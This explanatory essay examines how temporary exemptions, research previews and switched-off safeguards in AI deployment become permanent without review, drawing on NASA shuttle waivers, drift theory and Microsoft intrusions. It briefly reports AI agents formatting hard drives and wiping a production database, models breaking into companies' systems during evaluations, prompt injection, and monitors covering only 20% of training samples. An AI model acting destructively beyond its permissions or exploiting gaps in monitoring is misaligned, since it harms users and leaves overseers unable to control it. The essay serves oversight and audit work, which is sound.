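# How temporary exemptions and research previews become permanent in AI deployment, and how to make someone decide

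## What makes a decision temporary

A provisional decision applies for a limited time, purpose or group, and whoever makes it expects to review it. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence make many such decisions. They release a product early to learn how people use it, or turn off a safeguard so that testers can see how a model behaves without it. They let their own staff use a model that isn't yet available to the public, and their customers let a software agent act without asking permission during a trial. Some of these arrangements end on time. Others continue after they have served their purpose, sometimes without anyone deciding that they should. A few terms help the people who grant, run or audit these arrangements tell the cases apart.

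### The basic terms

*Beyond Standard Defaults*, a study of green purchasing, defines a default as a choice set in advance that takes effect when people do not step in. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a paid speed setting in its coding tool. According to its guide, *Fast mode*, the setting stays on in later sessions once a user has switched it on, so an individual's trial continues until somebody stops it. Business customers start with the setting off until an account owner enables it.

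An exemption is permission not to follow a rule or use a safeguard that would otherwise apply. For example, an aircraft operator that cannot comply with a US aviation rule may ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for an exemption. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ* lists what the request must contain. Some fields call similar permissions waivers, deviations or exceptions.

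A safeguard is a measure around a model that prevents or detects harm. It may be a classifier (a program that sorts requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable), a monitor that tracks what the model does, or a prompt for a person to approve an action. For example, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports stronger protections against sensitive requests about hacking and against repeated misuse.

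Internal use is a company's use of a model it has not released, such as when its engineers write code with the model months before customers get it.

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI published a short addendum to one for its coding agent Codex while Codex was still a preview. *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing*, a review of the product, credited the company for this because it could easily have used the preview label as a reason to publish nothing. An early-release label can thus become an argument for other exemptions, such as not having to publish safety information.

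### What makers promise at each stage of release

A research preview is a release that its maker labels as early and subject to change. Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a proactive agent, opened as a research preview to subscribers on two paid plans on 21 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. General availability is the stage at which a maker offers a product as finished, with its normal terms and support. Google made its voice model Gemini 3.8 Live generally available on 15 September 2026.

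Each AI company defines its own release labels. In Anthropic's *Features overview*, "research preview" is a qualifier on the label "beta". Anthropic releases beta features to gather feedback. It may change them significantly or withdraw them, and it does not guarantee them for ongoing production use, meaning work that customers or operations depend on. Generally available features are stable, fully supported and recommended for production. OpenAI's *Feature Maturity* defines four labels for Codex features. It advises users to avoid features "under development", to use "experimental" ones at their own risk, to use "beta" ones for most evaluations and pilots, and to rely on "stable" ones in production.

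These definitions cover reliability and support but are much vaguer about time. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* offer beta services "on a temporary basis" and set no end date. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, set none either, and OpenAI gives no warranty that a beta service will ever become generally available. Google publishes typical durations, which are not binding in any particular case. Google Cloud puts the average preview at about six months, and for its Maps products Google expects most previews to reach general availability within 12 months, "but this may vary". Some ordinary software contracts set a firmer limit. Law Insider's *Common use of Beta Services Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in 33 contracts, that ends a beta trial after one year or when the product becomes generally available, whichever comes first, unless the parties state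 otherwise.

The missing date matters partly because customers bear more of the risk while a service is labeled a beta or preview. Anthropic caps its liability for beta services at $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is less. OpenAI excludes beta services from any promise to cover customers' legal claims. A customer who depends on a long-running preview stays on these weaker terms for as long as the label lasts. Anthropic has also softened its warning against such dependence, from beta services "are not suitable for production use" in an earlier version of its *Service Specific Terms* to "may not be suitable" in the current one.

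A label is also poor evidence of a review. Anthropic's features may enter at any stage and skip stages, so a product can be generally available without ever having been a preview. The label doesn't show how many people have access either, since Google offers some generally available Maps products only to a limited group of customers. One feature can also carry two labels at once. A later edition of Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists the speed setting as available on Claude Opus 5.5 and as a research preview on Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. To find out whether an arrangement is temporary, one has to look at the decision behind the label.

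### The parts of a provisional decision

A complete provisional decision has five parts: a scope, a reason, an owner, an end condition and an expiry rule. Older safety bureaucracies ask for most of these in writing. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) requires anyone at the agency who wants relief from a mission safety requirement to name the requirement, describe the departure from it and give the reasons. They must also describe the change in risk, the substitute measures, and whether and when they will comply. A waiver form from the US Defense Contract Management Agency has fields for the justification, the expiration, the approval authority and whether the request is for a renewal.

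In an invented example, a company requires its AI coding agent to ask a person before it deletes any file. The data team is moving old billing records to a new system, and the agent's questions are holding up the work. The head of data signs an exemption that lets the agent delete files in the billing archive without asking, because the team has already checked the list of files to delete. The exemption lasts until the move is finished or until 30 June, whichever comes first. The head of data is responsible for it, and on the end date the approval prompt automatically comes back. Removing these parts one at a time shows what each one does.

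- The scope is the set of people, systems and actions that the decision covers. Without it the agent may delete files anywhere, and another team can copy the setting in the belief that it has permission.
- The reason is the need that the decision serves. Without it a reviewer cannot tell whether the need has passed, or whether a checked list of files was ever part of the bargain.
- The owner is the named person who answers for the decision. Without one, an auditor who finds the prompt switched off has nobody to ask, and each engineer can assume that a colleague is keeping an eye on it.
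- The end condition is the date or event at which the permission runs out. Without it the exemption is never overdue, so no day arrives on which anyone has to think about it.
- The expiry rule is what happens on the end date if nobody acts. Without it 30 June goes by and the prompt stays off, because nobody has arranged for it to come back.

A decision's scope can be limited by purpose, place or group. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) gave outside researchers access to unreleased models "only for safety research purposes" and let OpenAI stop that access. Anthropic limited the beta of a personal finance feature to customers in the United States on any of three paid plans.

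The expiry rule, the default that applies when an arrangement ends, is the easiest part to forget because an end date looks complete without one. It can take different forms. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would remove fast mode from Claude Opus 4.8 a month later, and its *Release notes* for developers specified that requests for fast mode would then return an error. For the older Opus 4.6, the company had chosen to let such requests run at standard speed and price instead. An error makes customers notice and choose, whereas some may not notice a fallback that keeps their work going. The FAA requires an exemption holder who wants an extension to petition at least 120 days before the exemption expires, so it lapses if the holder does nothing.

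### Withdrawal, confirmation and hardening

Withdrawal ends the arrangement, so the ordinary rule applies again or the early product is no longer available. For example, Google set 5 October 2026 as the shutdown date for a preview version of its Antigravity agent.

Confirmation is a recorded decision, based on evidence gathered since the start, to make the arrangement permanent. In the invented case, the head of data might review the log in late June, find that the agent deleted several thousand files and none in error, and sign a standing rule that it need not ask when it works from a checked list. Every element of the definition is necessary, and a procedure in US aviation law has only some of them. Under eCFR's *General Rulemaking Procedures*, the FAA can issue a rule that it expects nobody to oppose. If no adverse comment arrives, generally within 60 days, the agency publishes a "confirmation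 document"; if one does arrive, it may withdraw the rule. This leaves a dated public record, but the only new evidence is that nobody objected, and it comes in before the rule has taken effect. An absence of complaints is not enough to confirm a provisional arrangement, because the purpose of a trial is to find out what happens during it.

The remaining outcome is hardening, in which the arrangement stays in force past its term or its reason without anyone having decided to keep it. In the invented case, the records moved in June, and in September the agent still deletes files without asking. A forgotten setting is enough to cause this, even if no one has broken a promise or hidden anything. Hardening can also occur alongside what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards as normal.

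An extension keeps an arrangement temporary. Someone has decided to continue it, so it has not become permanent by default, but its future comes up for decision again on the new date. A long run of extensions may still deserve suspicion, particularly if each one repeats the reasons given for the last.

Previews and exemptions can both rightly become permanent. Makers run previews to learn whether a product should become standard, so a preview that becomes standard after a review on good evidence has worked as intended. NASA's rule describes requests for relief as "an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements". That seems right, because if many careful people need relief from the same requirement, it may be badly written, and changing it would be better than renewing the waivers for ever. An older NASA briefing, *Waiver Process*, had a separate category for permanent relief,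 called an "exception", which it reserved for requirements that did not apply to the work at all. Difficulty, expense and lack of time did not qualify. On that approach, an exemption may be permanent if somebody establishes that the reason for it is permanent.

Hardening is a problem because the arrangement continues after the judgement behind it no longer applies. The head of data accepted a risk for one archive, one checked list and a few weeks, but nobody has accepted the risk of an agent deleting unlisted files in September. That risk may be small, and a review might well have approved it, but without the review the company does not know.

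### Five questions for every case

Five questions are enough to place a real case among these outcomes, or to show that the record is too thin to place it.

1. What was temporary?
2. What limit was stated?
3. When did the limit fall?
4. Who decided what happened then?
5. On what evidence?

A small example is the rule NASA (2010) issued in May 2010 on how its Glenn Research Center should handle deviations and waivers. It was temporary in that it had an expiry date, 17 May 2015. In April 2015, a few weeks before that date, the centre extended it by a year. It did so again in April 2016 and granted a third extension in May 2017. The first three questions therefore have clear answers. On the fourth, the change log cites the procedure under which the centre granted each extension but names no person. On the fifth, the entries for the first two extensions give no evidence that the rule still worked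 well. The rule did not become permanent by default, because someone acted before each expiry date, but the log does not show whether anyone examined its contents closely.

Records of AI products also tend to omit who made a decision and the evidence behind it. Anthropic's note on the removal of fast mode from Opus 4.8, for example, includes the feature, the date and the expiry rule, but neither of these. The omission hardly matters for a speed setting, but it matters more when a safeguard is temporarily missing.

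Some regulators do require answers to the last two questions. The FAA places each petition for exemption and its decision in a public docket, and keeps a searchable database of the exemptions it has granted. A petitioner must explain why the exemption would not harm safety, or how it would keep safety at least at the level the rule provides. A US nuclear rule on worker fatigue, reproduced by FindLaw, even limits how old the evidence can be. A supervisor must assess the worker face to face no more than four hours before work under the waiver begins, and the plant operator must document the circumstances that made the waiver necessary.

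AI companies have no general duty of that kind for their previews and internal exemptions, and public records often don't show who decided or on what evidence. The lack of a record doesn't establish whether a review took place, since a company may have examined a preview for weeks and published only the new label. A confident press release adds little. Calling a case hardening requires positive evidence that the arrangement outlasted its term or reason and that nobody decided to keep it, such as an admission by the company, an investigator's finding or an internal log. Where the record has only a lapsed date and a product still running, the accurate entry for who decided and on what evidence is "unknown".

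## Why temporary arrangements last

Some arrangements outlast their term because nobody looks at them again. Others last despite repeated reviews because reviewers apply a slightly looser standard each time. Both happened in the US space shuttle program, and the inquiries into its two fatal accidents recorded how in unusual detail.

### Measuring each case against the last one

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one booster rocket, letting hot gas burn through the rocket's wall. NASA had been finding damaged O-rings for years. The presidential commission that investigated the accident suggested that managers under pressure to launch on time had knowingly broken the agency's rules.

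Diane Vaughan first studied the case as an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls examining the three most controversial apparent rule violations and finding that all of them had complied with NASA's rules. Vaughan then drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to reconstruct the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, and concluded that the accident came from mistake rather than misconduct. An audit that looked only for broken rules would have missed the problem.

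Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a cycle of five steps. A sign of possible danger appears, such as a scorched seal. Officials formally acknowledge it. Engineers review the evidence. Officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When the next damaged seal comes back, the engineers compare it with the damage they accepted last time rather than the original design, so the standard changes without anyone deciding to change it.

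Before the Challenger accident, engineers came to accept more and more damage to the rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster joints. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), any such damage violated the original design specifications. Once engineers had judged that the joint could tolerate some erosion, they took further erosion as evidence that it was behaving as predicted. In January 1985, after a launch that followed three exceptionally cold nights, they found that hot gas had eroded a primary ring and reached the backup ring. They came to regard even this as minor, because the erosion was within their experience, the backup ring was undamaged and such cold was unlikely to return. They therefore thought that getting better temperature data could wait. A year later, when engineers at the boosters' manufacturer objected to launching Challenger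 in freezing weather, they had no test data to support the objection.

NASA did not intend to accept the damage permanently, and its engineers were working on a lasting fix for the joint while launches continued. The sign of Vaughan's mechanism is an approval justified by the previous approval instead of the original requirement. A reviewer can check for it by comparing the newest approval with the original requirement and asking whether anyone would have signed that approval on the first day.

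The pattern recurred 17 years later with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003 because insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its left wing during launch. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, the review before the next launch accepted the foam loss by restating earlier assessments. Managers set a deadline for corrective action that fell after that launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. Linda Ham, a senior manager who had attended the review, later wrote in an email that the review's rationale "was lousy then and still is". When engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the danger without images that could have shown the damage.

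The board's report supports Vaughan's theory less than it seems to, because she wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents (*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, NASA, 2006). The moved deadline and the email are better evidence because they date from before anyone had a theory of the accident to defend.

### Practical drift, migration and drift into failure

Vaughan's process runs through formal approvals, but the one Scott Snook describes in *Friendly Fire* (2000) needs none. The book studies a 1994 accident over northern Iraq in which two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters, killing 26 people. Snook, a former US Army officer, uses the term practical drift for the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, and nothing goes wrong as long as the units seldom depend on one another. This becomes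 dangerous when they do, because each assumes that the others still follow the written rules. The helicopter crews, for instance, were not using the identification code that the fighter pilots expected in that area. Approval forms won't reveal practical drift, because nobody asked for approval, but an auditor can recognise it when the people who do a job describe it differently from the manual, and when one team is surprised to learn how another works.

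In a 1997 paper, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organisation as working inside three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push away from financial failure and workers push away from overload, so the work moves towards the accident boundary, where the opposing pressure is weaker. Layers of protection make that boundary hard to see, because a team can remove one layer and notice no difference while the others hold. The sign of this drift is a run of changes that all save time or money, with hardly any that restore a safety margin.

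Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011), which has the widest scope, describes how organisations short of resources and facing competition move towards failure in small steps, each sensible given what people knew at the time. The inspectors' standards shift along with everyone else's. One of Dekker's main examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a screw that moved part of the tail wore out. Over the years, the airline had lengthened the interval between lubrications in several steps, and the regulator had accepted them. The warning sign is a series of small relaxations that were approved without anyone approving the total change.

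These differences affect what a reviewer should do. If approvals have been drifting, the reviewer should go back to the original requirement. If practice has drifted from the manual, someone has to watch the work. On Rasmussen's account, someone has to push deliberately in the other direction, such as a person with the power to refuse a saving. On Dekker's, the reviewer has to consider the combined effect of all the steps. Dekker's account is the hardest to test, because if every step was reasonable when people took it, an observer can't easily say in advance which steps are drift and which are ordinary improvement.

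### Waivers that nobody reviewed

The shuttle program also let waivers last through neglect. NASA kept a list of critical items, parts whose failure could endanger the shuttle, and granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace one. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 5,396 hazards on the list. Of these, 4,222 were in the gravest categories, covering failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and about three in four of those (3,233) had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers, over 1,160, had gone ten years without a review.

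The figure measures missed reviews, and many of the waivers may have been harmless. After the accident NASA spent two years reviewing every known departure from its shuttle requirements. Kelly (2005) reported in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* that the number of waivers fell from nearly 6,000 to about 500. This count is broader than the board's, and the two are not comparable. Thousands of the waivers had covered parts that no longer flew, systems that engineers had since redesigned or procedures that no longer mattered, and some were duplicates.

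But even the harmless waivers did damage, because they hid the others. A team that examined the program after a dangerous engine malfunction in 1999 had already warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, hid the accepted risks from the managers who decided on launches. A very old or missing last-review date is an easy sign of neglect to check for, as is a waiver for something that no longer exists.

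### What a run of successes can prove

Many of these decisions relied on the argument that the arrangement had worked so far. That argument has some force, and a short calculation shows how much.

If an arrangement fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent, the chance of no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* uses without a failure. This rate, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For all but very small *n*, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were any higher, *n* uses without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

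Challenger's last flight followed 24 successful shuttle missions. For that record, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/24, or 12.5%, and the exact formula gives 11.7%. So the flight record alone could not rule out a shuttle that failed about one time in eight.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | 1 in 8 |
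| 100 | 3% | 1 in 33 |
| 300 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

The 12% is an upper bound, not an estimate of the shuttle's actual risk. Over its whole life the shuttle lost two of 135 flights, about 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of 24 successes in a row is about 70%, so a system dangerous enough to kill two crews would most likely have looked fine at that stage. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle as low as one in 100,000. To support that number from flights alone, they would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

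The formula also assumes that the trials are comparable with the case at hand, and for Challenger they weren't. None of the 24 earlier launches had taken place in such cold. Because temperature mattered to the seals, the number of comparable trials was close to zero, and with no trials the upper bound is 100%. The record also counted as 24 successes only because NASA defined failure as losing the shuttle. Anyone who counted damaged seals as failures would have found several.

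Suppose the agent from the invented example, which deletes old billing records without asking, finishes 300 jobs with no mistakes in the log. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1% per job. Then the supplier replaces the model, or a colleague gives the agent a new tool or points it at a different archive. The old jobs are still some evidence, but they tested a different arrangement. A strict reviewer would count only the jobs since the last change that could affect the failure rate. A more lenient one might give the old jobs half weight, which turns 300 into 150 and doubles the bound to 2%. The weight is a guess, so whoever chooses it should write it down. Jobs that closely resemble one another are also weaker evidence than the same number of varied jobs, because repeating them can't reveal a fault that none of them could trigger.

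Failures can also go unnoticed. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of recent AI incidents by two Georgetown University researchers, notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two cases the company reported. At that coverage, 1,000 runs without an alert amount to only 200 checked runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

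A written justification that treats an arrangement's survival as proof that it is safe is easy to spot. It mentions the absence of incidents but omits the number of trials, what has changed since they began, and how anyone would have detected a failure.

### Effort now, risk later

Inertia is one reason many temporary arrangements last. In experiments published in 1988, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that people chose an option more often when it was presented as the status quo. Once a safeguard has been off for a while, leaving it off has this advantage. By then the people who remember why it was on may have left, and turning it back on seems like the change that needs justifying. The sign of inertia is that nobody can say who made the last decision or when.

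Users also come to depend on the arrangement. By 2002 NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this date influenced many decisions in the months before the accident. The schedule had no room for a long pause to fix the foam. On a much smaller scale, a customer who builds a product on a preview feature, or a team that plans its week around an agent that doesn't stop to ask, will object to ending the arrangement. Dependence has become the reason for continuing when people argue only about what would break and no longer mention why the arrangement began.

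The costs fall at different times and on different people. Say that restoring an approval prompt would take an engineer two days, worth $2,000, and that leaving it off adds a 1% chance each month of an accident costing $50,000. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. The expected loss is $500 a month, so after four months the total equals the cost of the repair, and it keeps growing. Yet in any one month, the team saves $2,000 by waiting and usually has no accident. If an accident does happen, another department or a customer may pay for most of it. A manager can therefore put off the repair every month for a reason that sounds sensible at the time, and end up with a result nobody would have chosen. A sign of this is that the task of ending the arrangement appears in plan after plan but never becomes the top priority.

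These ordinary causes can be explained without a theory of organisational culture, and they have simpler remedies. For example, an expiry rule that automatically restores the safeguard prevents most inertia, but it does little to stop a committee from renewing the exemption by comparing it with last year's.

### The case for drift in AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the same drift as NASA. They draw four mechanisms from Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Each mechanism has a counterpart in the handling of exemptions.

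- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who urge caution have to prove their case and the people who want to go ahead don't. At an AI company the obstacle might be an evaluation that could delay a release. A reviewer should ask who had to bring evidence when an exemption last came up for renewal.
- False assurance from prior success is the survival argument again. A model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release, and the company takes this as proof that both the model and the tests are good. The sign is a safety case for a new model that leans on the record of the old one.
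- Structural secrecy means that the division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, although nobody is hiding anything. During Columbia's flight, worried emails from engineers never reached the managers in charge of the mission. In an AI company, the person who renews an exemption may never have seen what the testers found.
- Erosion of independent oversight sets in when inspectors come to rely on those they inspect. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA nominally oversaw. AI companies define, run and enforce most of the evaluations that are meant to constrain them. An exemption shows the same weakness when one team writes it, grants it and reviews it.

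The mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence that they already operate in AI companies is uneven. It is strongest on oversight, where the companies' published policies show who runs the evaluations, and much weaker on production pressure. Barkett and colleagues assert that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier. Those three predate all of today's products, so they cannot show how a company now decides on a release. The researchers concede that they have no smoking gun.

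The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on the blog Embrace The Red. A language model doesn't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has hidden other instructions in the material it reads (prompt injection). Other software should therefore check the model's output before it takes effect. Rehberger observes that suppliers and customers increasingly let the output trigger serious actions without such checks. This usually goes well, so they relax further, and some drop human oversight altogether. The drift comes from "temporary" shortcuts that become normal, and in time people forget why the checks existed.

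This account fits provisional decisions more closely than the broader one, because an auditor can find a shortcut in a settings file and date it. It also shows a limit of the 3/*n* bound for clean records, which assumes that failures occur at a constant rate, whereas an attacker chooses when to act. Three hundred days without a failure may only mean that nobody has tried yet, and somebody might try once the agent gets access to something valuable. Some of Rehberger's examples, such as agents that formatted hard drives or wiped a production database, support the argument less well. They show that trust in an agent can be misplaced, but not how people came to trust it.

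The survival argument can apply to a whole industry. Willison (2025), a programmer who wrote about the essay when it appeared, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused economic harm that made headlines.

### Objections to the theory

Critics of drift theory can point out that its classic cases all ended in disaster. If a hundred companies let old exemptions pile up and two of them have an accident, investigators will find the exemptions at those two and blame them, even though the other 98 have the same pile. Barkett and colleagues accept the point, and say that their cases show how the dynamics work, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found such dynamics in all five industries studied, from oil and gas to healthcare. This makes drift look common, but if it is common and accidents are rare, most drift must end without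 an accident.

Vaughan has partly answered the objection. *Dead Reckoning* (2021) studies air traffic control, which Vaughan (2024) presents as a "negative case", an organisation that mostly gets things right. The theory needs comparisons of this sort, but a single one is not enough to estimate how much drift raises the risk.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge old approvals fairly. Feynman compared flying the shuttle with its known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that this description is possible only afterwards, since a person playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. NASA's engineers saw one damaged seal, then several flights on which everything worked, then another damaged seal, and each decision seemed correct on its own. Accepting a surprise is sometimes just learning, and a well-founded decision to relax a rule can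 look exactly like drift from the outside. A fair reviewer therefore has to judge an old approval by what its signatories could have known when they signed it.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell learning from normalization. A company that is learning should change its safety policies when new safety information comes in, while one that is normalizing should loosen them when a competitor makes a move. The test would work on exemptions too, if someone has recorded when each one was extended and why. However, safety findings and rival releases often arrive in the same month, so a few revisions will rarely show which one the company is responding to.

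The most direct challenge is that the AI record has not established normalization of deviance. Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 18 incidents documented between February and September 2026, including the evaluations in which models broke into real companies' systems, with eleven families of theory. The incidents fit some older ideas in safety research well, such as the idea that warnings can build up for weeks before anyone acts on them. But they called the normalization of deviance a hypothesis. Vaughan's theory is about repeated acceptance, and one episode per organisation cannot show repetition. Their sample also contains only departures that somebody noticed and disclosed, and no cases in which things went well.

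On present evidence, Lemieux and Abouzeid have the stronger argument. Vaughan could trace almost a decade of dated risk assessments for a single joint, but nothing comparable is public for any AI company. The four mechanisms still give a reviewer good questions to ask, but they don't justify concluding that a particular company has normalized anything. A company could produce the missing evidence without much difficulty by keeping the written reasons for each extension of an exemption. After four or five extensions, a reader could see whether managers were still comparing the risk with the original requirement or only with what they had accepted the last time.

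## Finding exceptions that nobody has reviewed

Nobody writes down reasons for extending an exemption that everyone has forgotten, so the first step has to be listing the exemptions that exist. NASA kept a list of its shuttle waivers, which let investigators count the ones that had gone ten years without a review. Few organisations keep a similar list of the test accounts, paused routines and switched-off checks in their computer systems. Two intrusions at Microsoft show where these can go unnoticed.

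### A key that outlived its retirement date

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, traces the intrusion to a stolen signing key.

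When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a digital pass sent with later requests, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens for every account it covers. Providers regularly replace, or "rotate", their keys so that a stolen key soon stops working.

Microsoft had automated key rotation in the login system for its business customers and intended to do the same in the older consumer system, where staff rotated the keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 it stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether, for the sensible reason that it had traced a major cloud outage to the manual process. But the Board's account of the pause includes no deadline for resuming rotation. Two years later, Microsoft still hadn't automated rotation in the consumer system, and the responsible teams got no alerts about the age of the active keys.

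The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but put this off because securing the consumer key system proved unexpectedly difficult. It invalidated the key on 24 June 2023, 27 months after the planned retirement date, when the State Department had noticed odd activity in its mail logs and contacted the company.

A routine check would have needed only a list of active keys with each key's creation date and planned retirement date. From April 2021, every check would have shown the 2016 key as overdue. Someone would still have had to act on the list, and Microsoft already knew it had paused rotation.

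Leaving the old key valid was only one of several failures. A consumer key should never have opened government mailboxes, but a separate flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens allowed it to. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. But whenever they stole it, they would have needed a newer one in 2023 if Microsoft had invalidated it on time.

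### A test account older than the rules

The second intrusion began in late November 2023, according to a Microsoft statement quoted in *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (Schneier, 2024). The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes how they got in.

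The hackers tried likely passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid a lockout. One password worked on an old account in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud not used for live work. The account did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The hackers then found an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to mailboxes. They took email from senior executives and from staff in the cybersecurity and legal departments. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began.

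The account was presumably created for a test. In its guidance, Microsoft doesn't explain what the test was, when it ended or why a test application needed access to corporate systems. It also names no owner or end date, so the age of the exception is unknown, although Microsoft calls both the account and the application "legacy".

Microsoft adds that if the same team set up the tenant today, its policies would require a second proof of identity. This suggests that the rule didn't cover the account because the account was older. Nobody may ever have granted it an exemption, so a search through a register of exemptions could have missed it. A list of accounts without a second proof of identity would have exposed the problem, as would a list of test applications with permissions in live systems. Microsoft now advises its customers to make similar checks, to look hardest at privileges that belong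 to accounts that are unknown or no longer in use, and to remove full mailbox access from any application that no longer needs it.

### How long switches and workarounds last

Intrusions reveal only the exceptions that somebody exploited. Program code reveals more, because developers keep a dated record of every change to it. Researchers have used these records to track feature switches, which are settings that turn part of a program on or off without a new release. Developers often add a switch to launch a feature gradually, and intend to delete it once the feature is stable.

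*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) tracks feature switches in two large open-source programs whose developers are supposed to remove them. In Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, developers added 603 switches in eight and a half years and removed 448. In GitLab, a platform for software teams, they added 3,442 in five years and removed 3,038.

The 74% removal figure for Kubernetes is too high. Developers reformatted or re-sorted existing switches three times, and each affected switch was counted as both a removal and a new addition. Leaving out about 210 such pairs lowers the share removed to roughly 60%.

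Half the switches in Kubernetes lasted at least 734 days, and half of those in GitLab lasted at least 185. These medians account for switches that are still in place. For removed switches alone, Tërnava found average lifespans of only 472 and 166 days. The oldest switch that developers had removed was 6.3 years old in Kubernetes and 4.6 years old in GitLab, and eight remaining switches in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab were already older than that. An organisation that measures only the exemptions it has closed will likewise underestimate how long exemptions last.

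Other projects remove switches faster. *On the Removal of Feature Toggles* (Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12 Python projects and found that three quarters of the switch components were gone within 49 weeks. It also summarises a 2016 study of 35 releases of Google's Chrome browser, in which half the switches survived more than 12 releases. Even 53% of those meant to be short-lived lasted more than ten releases. The number in use kept rising, apart from a dip when Google ran a clean-up campaign. Rahman's *Feature Toggle Usage Patterns* counted about 3,100 switches, some of them dead, in Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome.

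Most leftover switches do little harm, but in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital reused one and made a mistake in deploying the code behind it. Hoyos and colleagues put the loss at about $460 million.

Programmers also mark shortcuts in their code with comments such as "temporary workaround". *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) tracks such comments through the histories of 159 projects built around large language models, using a classifier to find them. The median comment lasted 553 days. By the end of the study, developers had removed 49% of the comments, but only 4% of the shortcuts that were the first in their file. These figures are rough, because 44% of the 377 flagged comments that the researchers checked by hand did not admit a shortcut. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) covers 49 software projects and counts only the shortcuts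 that developers eventually fixed. Of these, 60% lasted at least 100 days and 20% lasted more than 1,000.

Developers seem to remove a comment sooner when it names an end condition. Maipradit, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, read 1,530 comments in ten Java projects and found 133 that were waiting for a particular problem to be solved. Developers had removed 93 of these, after a median of 42 days. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 553 days above, because that one comes from different projects and accounts for comments still in place.

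Even a clear end condition didn't always lead developers to remove a comment promptly. Of the 40 comments that remained, ten were waiting for something that had already happened. Of the comments that developers did remove after the event, they removed about half the same day but took more than a year to remove 13%. That 13% appears to be just four comments, too few to estimate reliably how often such long delays happen.

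### Security approvals that ran out

Audits of US government computer systems are a closer match for the exemptions in this field, because they concern permissions with an official end date. A federal agency must assess each system against security standards and authorise it before use. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, had 21 systems due for authorisation in fiscal year 2014 and failed to authorise 11 of them on time, its assistant inspector general for audits told Congress (Esser (2015)). According to The Washington Times (2015), the agency had 47 systems in all. Investigators recommended shutting down the systems with lapsed authorisations, but the director kept them running.

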